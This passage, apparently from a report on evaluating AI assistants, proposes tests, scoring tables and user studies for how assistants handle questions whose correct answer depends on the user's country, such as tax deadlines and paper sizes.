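None of these tests compares the same question with and without a country in enough detail to show why a model fails. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) provide much of what such a test needs. They rewrote 100 legal problems from Reddit to remove clues to location, then set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Lawyers checked whether three models from late 2024 summarised the relevant law correctly. The error rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

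Because the problems were identical, harder questions in one city can't explain the differences. The version that names the place is also essential, because the models in the study were wrong every time they cited the tenancy law of New South Wales, Sydney's state. Asking those users where they lived would not have helped them.

A fuller test would put each question in three versions: with the country stated, implied by a clue, and absent. Reading the three results together shows what needs fixing. For a user in Leeds who asks when the tax year ends:

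| Country stated | Country implied by "HMRC" | Country absent | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | Wrong date | Any reply | The model can't supply the British date |
| 5 April | 31 December | 31 December | It overlooks the clue |
| 5 April | 5 April | 31 December, with no country | It guesses silently |
| Asks for the country | Asks for the country | Asks for the country | It asks without checking the message |
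| 5 April | 5 April | A question, or dates labelled by country | None |

Some test messages should contain clues that are too weak to identify the country. For example, if a message contains "colour", a reply that switches to British law without saying so should fail. Other messages should contain clues that point to the wrong place, such as when someone who lives elsewhere mentions a flight to Leeds.

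The test should also pair every language with every country, so that it includes a Korean speaker in Australia as well as one in South Korea. Four languages and six countries make 24 combinations. Each question then has 24 versions that state the country, 24 that imply it and four that leave it out, because the version without a country is the same for all speakers of a language. With 100 questions, that makes 5,200 prompts.

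Another 100 questions in four languages would have the same answer everywhere, such as how many days are in a leap year. Asking for the user's country is a mistake on these questions, and whenever the message already gives it. In an emergency, replying with only a question is a mistake even when the message doesn't give the country. Running each of the 5,600 prompts five times would produce 28,000 replies.

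The developer should report useful and needless clarifying questions separately, because the test contains far more locale-ambiguous user questions than real conversations do. Even if the test results look good, needless clarifying questions could outnumber useful ones in real use, as with CIGAsk.

### Scoring the four kinds of reply

A single score is still useful for comparing two versions of an assistant. The values from the earlier decision rule can provide one, with printer paper as the low-stakes case and the tax deadline as the high-stakes one.

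The averages below are for English questions that contain no clue to the user's country. They are based on the earlier estimate that 39% of these users are in the United States, and on the assumption that the American answer is wrong for everyone else. The multi-country answer covers the United States, India and the United Kingdom, where 57% of these users are.

| Reply | Covers the user's country | Doesn't, low stakes | Doesn't, high stakes | Average, low stakes | Average, high stakes |
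|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | 1.00 | −0.20 | −4.00 | 0.27 | −2.05 |
| Stated assumption | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Multi-country answer | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Clarifying question | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Asking does best here at both levels because 39% is too low for a good guess. For printer paper, though, a better list would be "Letter in the United States and Canada, A4 in most other countries", which covers almost everyone and would score about 0.95.

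An assistant that always asked would score 0.90 on every question, even those where a direct answer scores 1, so it would score lower than one that asks only when it needs to. A reply that labels an American date as British should score no better than a silent guess. Emergencies need their own scoring values, with a much larger penalty for delay.

The score for a stated assumption still depends heavily on the share of users who notice a wrong country, assumed here to be 90%. If that share were 6 in 21, the rate from the pilot by Zheng and colleagues, the high-stakes average would fall from 0.59 to −1.21. Developers should publish the assumed share beside the score and show how the ranking changes as the share varies.

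### Sources of error

A judge model may share the assistant's default country and mark an American date as correct for a user who lives elsewhere. The safest approach is to give the judge the user's country and the right answer, and have it record only which answer the reply gives, which country the reply names, and whether the reply includes a question. Ordinary software can then calculate a score from those facts, and people from each country can check a sample.

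Results can vary between setups even when the criteria are fixed. Inspect Evals used GPT-4o mini as the judge on 250 of HealthBench's hard conversations, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.21, compared with 0.02 in OpenAI's paper. The judge may explain only part of the gap, because the sample was also smaller and some settings may have differed. Developers should therefore use the same judge and settings when comparing assistants.

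Replies also vary between identical runs, as Żatuchin found with software recommendations. Curran and colleagues sent each prompt ten times and graded only the most common reply. A test of this behaviour should instead record the share of each kind of reply, because grading only the most common one would hide too much. If a model guesses silently six times and asks four times, the most common reply is a silent guess, although 40% of users would have seen a question.

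Running a question more often doesn't make up for having few questions. If a model guesses silently on 10% of 100 independent questions, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100) = 0.059

Consumer products may add a location that the tester can't see. Someone who tests ChatGPT from an office in London may conclude that the model recognises British users, when the product got their location from the network address. Testing through the API with the location field empty avoids this, although a search tool may still default to the United States. Most people don't use the API, so testers should also run the consumer product, with memory off and connections from several countries, and record the connection's country with every reply.

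Simulated users are unrealistically cooperative in tests, as they are in training. Some should ignore the assistant's question, give a city name that exists in two countries, or name the country they are in when they pay tax in another. The test would then show whether the assistant notices that it still lacks the information it needs.

Finally, correct answers change over time. A tax threshold may be right in March and wrong in April, so a model could lose points for having newer information than the test. *Beyond the Rubric* recommends criteria that include a region and a date. Testers should also record an official source for each stored answer and check it before every round of testing.

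### What only real users can show

No automated test can establish whether people notice a wrong assumption or resent being asked. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on asking. The Google researchers had Americans discuss their own health questions with different assistants.

In one study, 8 of 10 people preferred an assistant that asked questions for four turns before answering to one that answered immediately. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor. In another study, the assistant gave long answers with questions placed inconsistently among them, and only 1 of 10 people answered any of the questions directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one thought they were rhetorical. A question such as "Do you pay tax somewhere else?" at the bottom of a long reply could also go unanswered, which is a reason to name the country in the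 opening words.

In the largest study, 130 people tried both an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask questions, in random order. They thought the version that asked questions was more helpful and better tailored to them. When they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference on efficiency or on which to use in future. The version that asked questions also showed its answer in a separate column, so the layout may explain part of the result.

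People expect questions when they describe symptoms to a doctor, but they may have less patience for them when they want to know which paper to buy. People outside the United States may react differently. The studies by Sayres and colleagues also didn't test whether anyone noticed when an answer was for the wrong country.

An experiment could measure whether people notice when an assistant gives them an answer for the wrong country. Researchers would recruit people in several countries, ask them to use an assistant to look up a local rule, and sometimes supply another country's answer. They would vary whether the reply named the country at the start, at the end or not at all, then count how many people objected or looked further. They would have to choose rules for which a wrong answer is harmless, and correct the answers afterwards. If 97% of people noticed a country named at the start and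 90% noticed one named at the end, about 190 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Resentment is harder to measure in a single session, because one question about a person's country is barely a nuisance. A company could randomly assign users to versions of an assistant that ask more or less often, and follow them for several weeks. It would record how often users answer, ignore the question or abandon the conversation, and ask a sample of them how they felt about being asked. It would need to report results separately for newcomers and people who write in a minority language, since they would probably face the most questions.
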